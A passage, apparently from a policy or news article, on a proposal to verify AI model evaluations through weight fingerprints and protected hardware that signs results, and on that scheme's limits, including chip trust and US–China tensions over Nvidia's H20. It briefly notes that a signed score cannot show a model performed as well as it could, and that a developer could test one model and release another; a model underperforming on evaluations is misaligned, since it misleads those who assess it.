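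Dong's proposal for verification by hardware or cryptography would suit closed models best. The developer would first publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A protected computer would then run the partner's private tasks on that model and sign the results, keeping the tasks hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the partner. In principle, very little besides the score would leak.

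The signature would prove which model produced the answers, but not that the tasks were good or that the model had performed as well as it could. A developer could also test one model and release another, unless the public service had to show the same fingerprint. Each side would also have to trust the chips, and the most advanced are American designs whose export Washington restricts. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chips, though the company denied that they had a back door.
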